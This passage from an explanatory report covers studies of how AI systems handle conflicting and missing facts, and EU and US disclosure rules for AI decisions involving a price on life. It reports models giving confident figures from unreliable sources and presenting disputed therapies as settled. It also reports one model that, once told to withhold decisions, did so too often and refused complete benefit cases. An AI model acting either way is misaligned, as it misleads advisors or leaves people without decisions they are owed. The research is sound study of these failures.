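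- *DRNOISE* (2026) added one plausible document with a wrong figure to a set of accurate records. Research agents did not consistently check the records once they had a direct answer. A blog post that misstates the official VSL could mislead an advisor in the same way.
- *ARCagent* (2026) describes how Grok-4.20, working from memory, treated graded exercise as an established therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome, without mentioning that NICE had advised against it in 2021 or that official guidelines disagree. A system that looked up the guidelines reported disagreements between them.

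Telling a model to watch for conflicts does not help much. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, gave three models contradictory documents on 100 topics and asked for short reports. About half the claims in the reports contradicted at least one of the documents. Detailed instructions to hedge and point out disagreements barely changed this and made one model slightly worse. The measure is somewhat harsh, because it can count "one source says X" as a one-sided claim even if the next sentence gives the other side. In a separate test with different models, they told each model which of its claims its sources disputed and had it answer again. This corrected 37% to 74% of the wrong answers that involved a conflict and made fewer than 4% of the right ones wrong.

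Missing facts cause the same trouble as conflicting ones. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on unemployment benefit cases from Colorado, many of which lacked a fact the law required. On average, the systems correctly withheld a decision in only 15% of the incomplete cases. Explicit instructions raised GPT 5.2's rate from 30% to 90%, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68% because it became too cautious. The researchers got 89% on both kinds of case by dividing the work among agents. One listed the facts the law required, a second checked each against the case, and a third reviewed the result before the system decided anything.

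Training also affects how well models decline to answer when they should. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found that training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer unanswerable questions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding shorter reasoning helps. Stronger models may also do better. In one case from *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), models were asked for a figure that a company had never published. Claude Opus 4.7 answered that it was not available, while the weaker Qwen 3.6 Plus gave a precise number from an anonymous blog.

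Given these results, it is unwise to rely on a model to detect that official prices differ. The method that worked in Colorado suggests a better design, in which people maintain a table of current official prices, ordinary software does the break-even calculation, and the model only explains the result.

### What the law makes institutions disclose

Neither the EU nor the United States seems to have a general law that requires an AI advisor to say that official prices on life conflict. Existing laws mostly require institutions to disclose that they use AI, or to explain a decision.

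The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they triage emergency patients, assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance, or help public bodies decide who gets benefits and health care. Developers must give the institutions that use these systems enough information to interpret the results. The institutions must tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. A system that a ministry uses to decide whether a crash barrier is worth its cost would probably fall outside these categories.

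EU data protection law already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It ruled that the company that ran the check had to explain the method it had actually used, and suggested that it could do so by telling her how different personal data would have changed the result. A break-even price gives a similar explanation by showing what price on life would change the result.

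US duties depend on the setting. When a federal agency proposes a rule, courts expect it to publish the main studies and data behind the rule, which would normally include its value of a statistical life (VSL). A White House memo of April 2025 gave agencies a year to assess the impact of AI systems that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and to offer appeals where appropriate, but it does not address the prices those systems use.

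Federal rules have required makers of certified medical-records software to show clinicians how the software's predictive tools work, including what data they were trained on. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping this requirement. California requires health insurers to describe in their written policies how they use AI to review treatment requests, and only a qualified clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary.

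The US requirement that comes closest to exposing a price on life is older than any of these and doesn't mention AI. If an employer's health plan refuses a claim because of an internal rule or guideline, the plan must include that rule in the refusal or supply it free on request. A patient could use this to obtain a written cost limit, but not one that is only implicit in what an algorithm optimizes.
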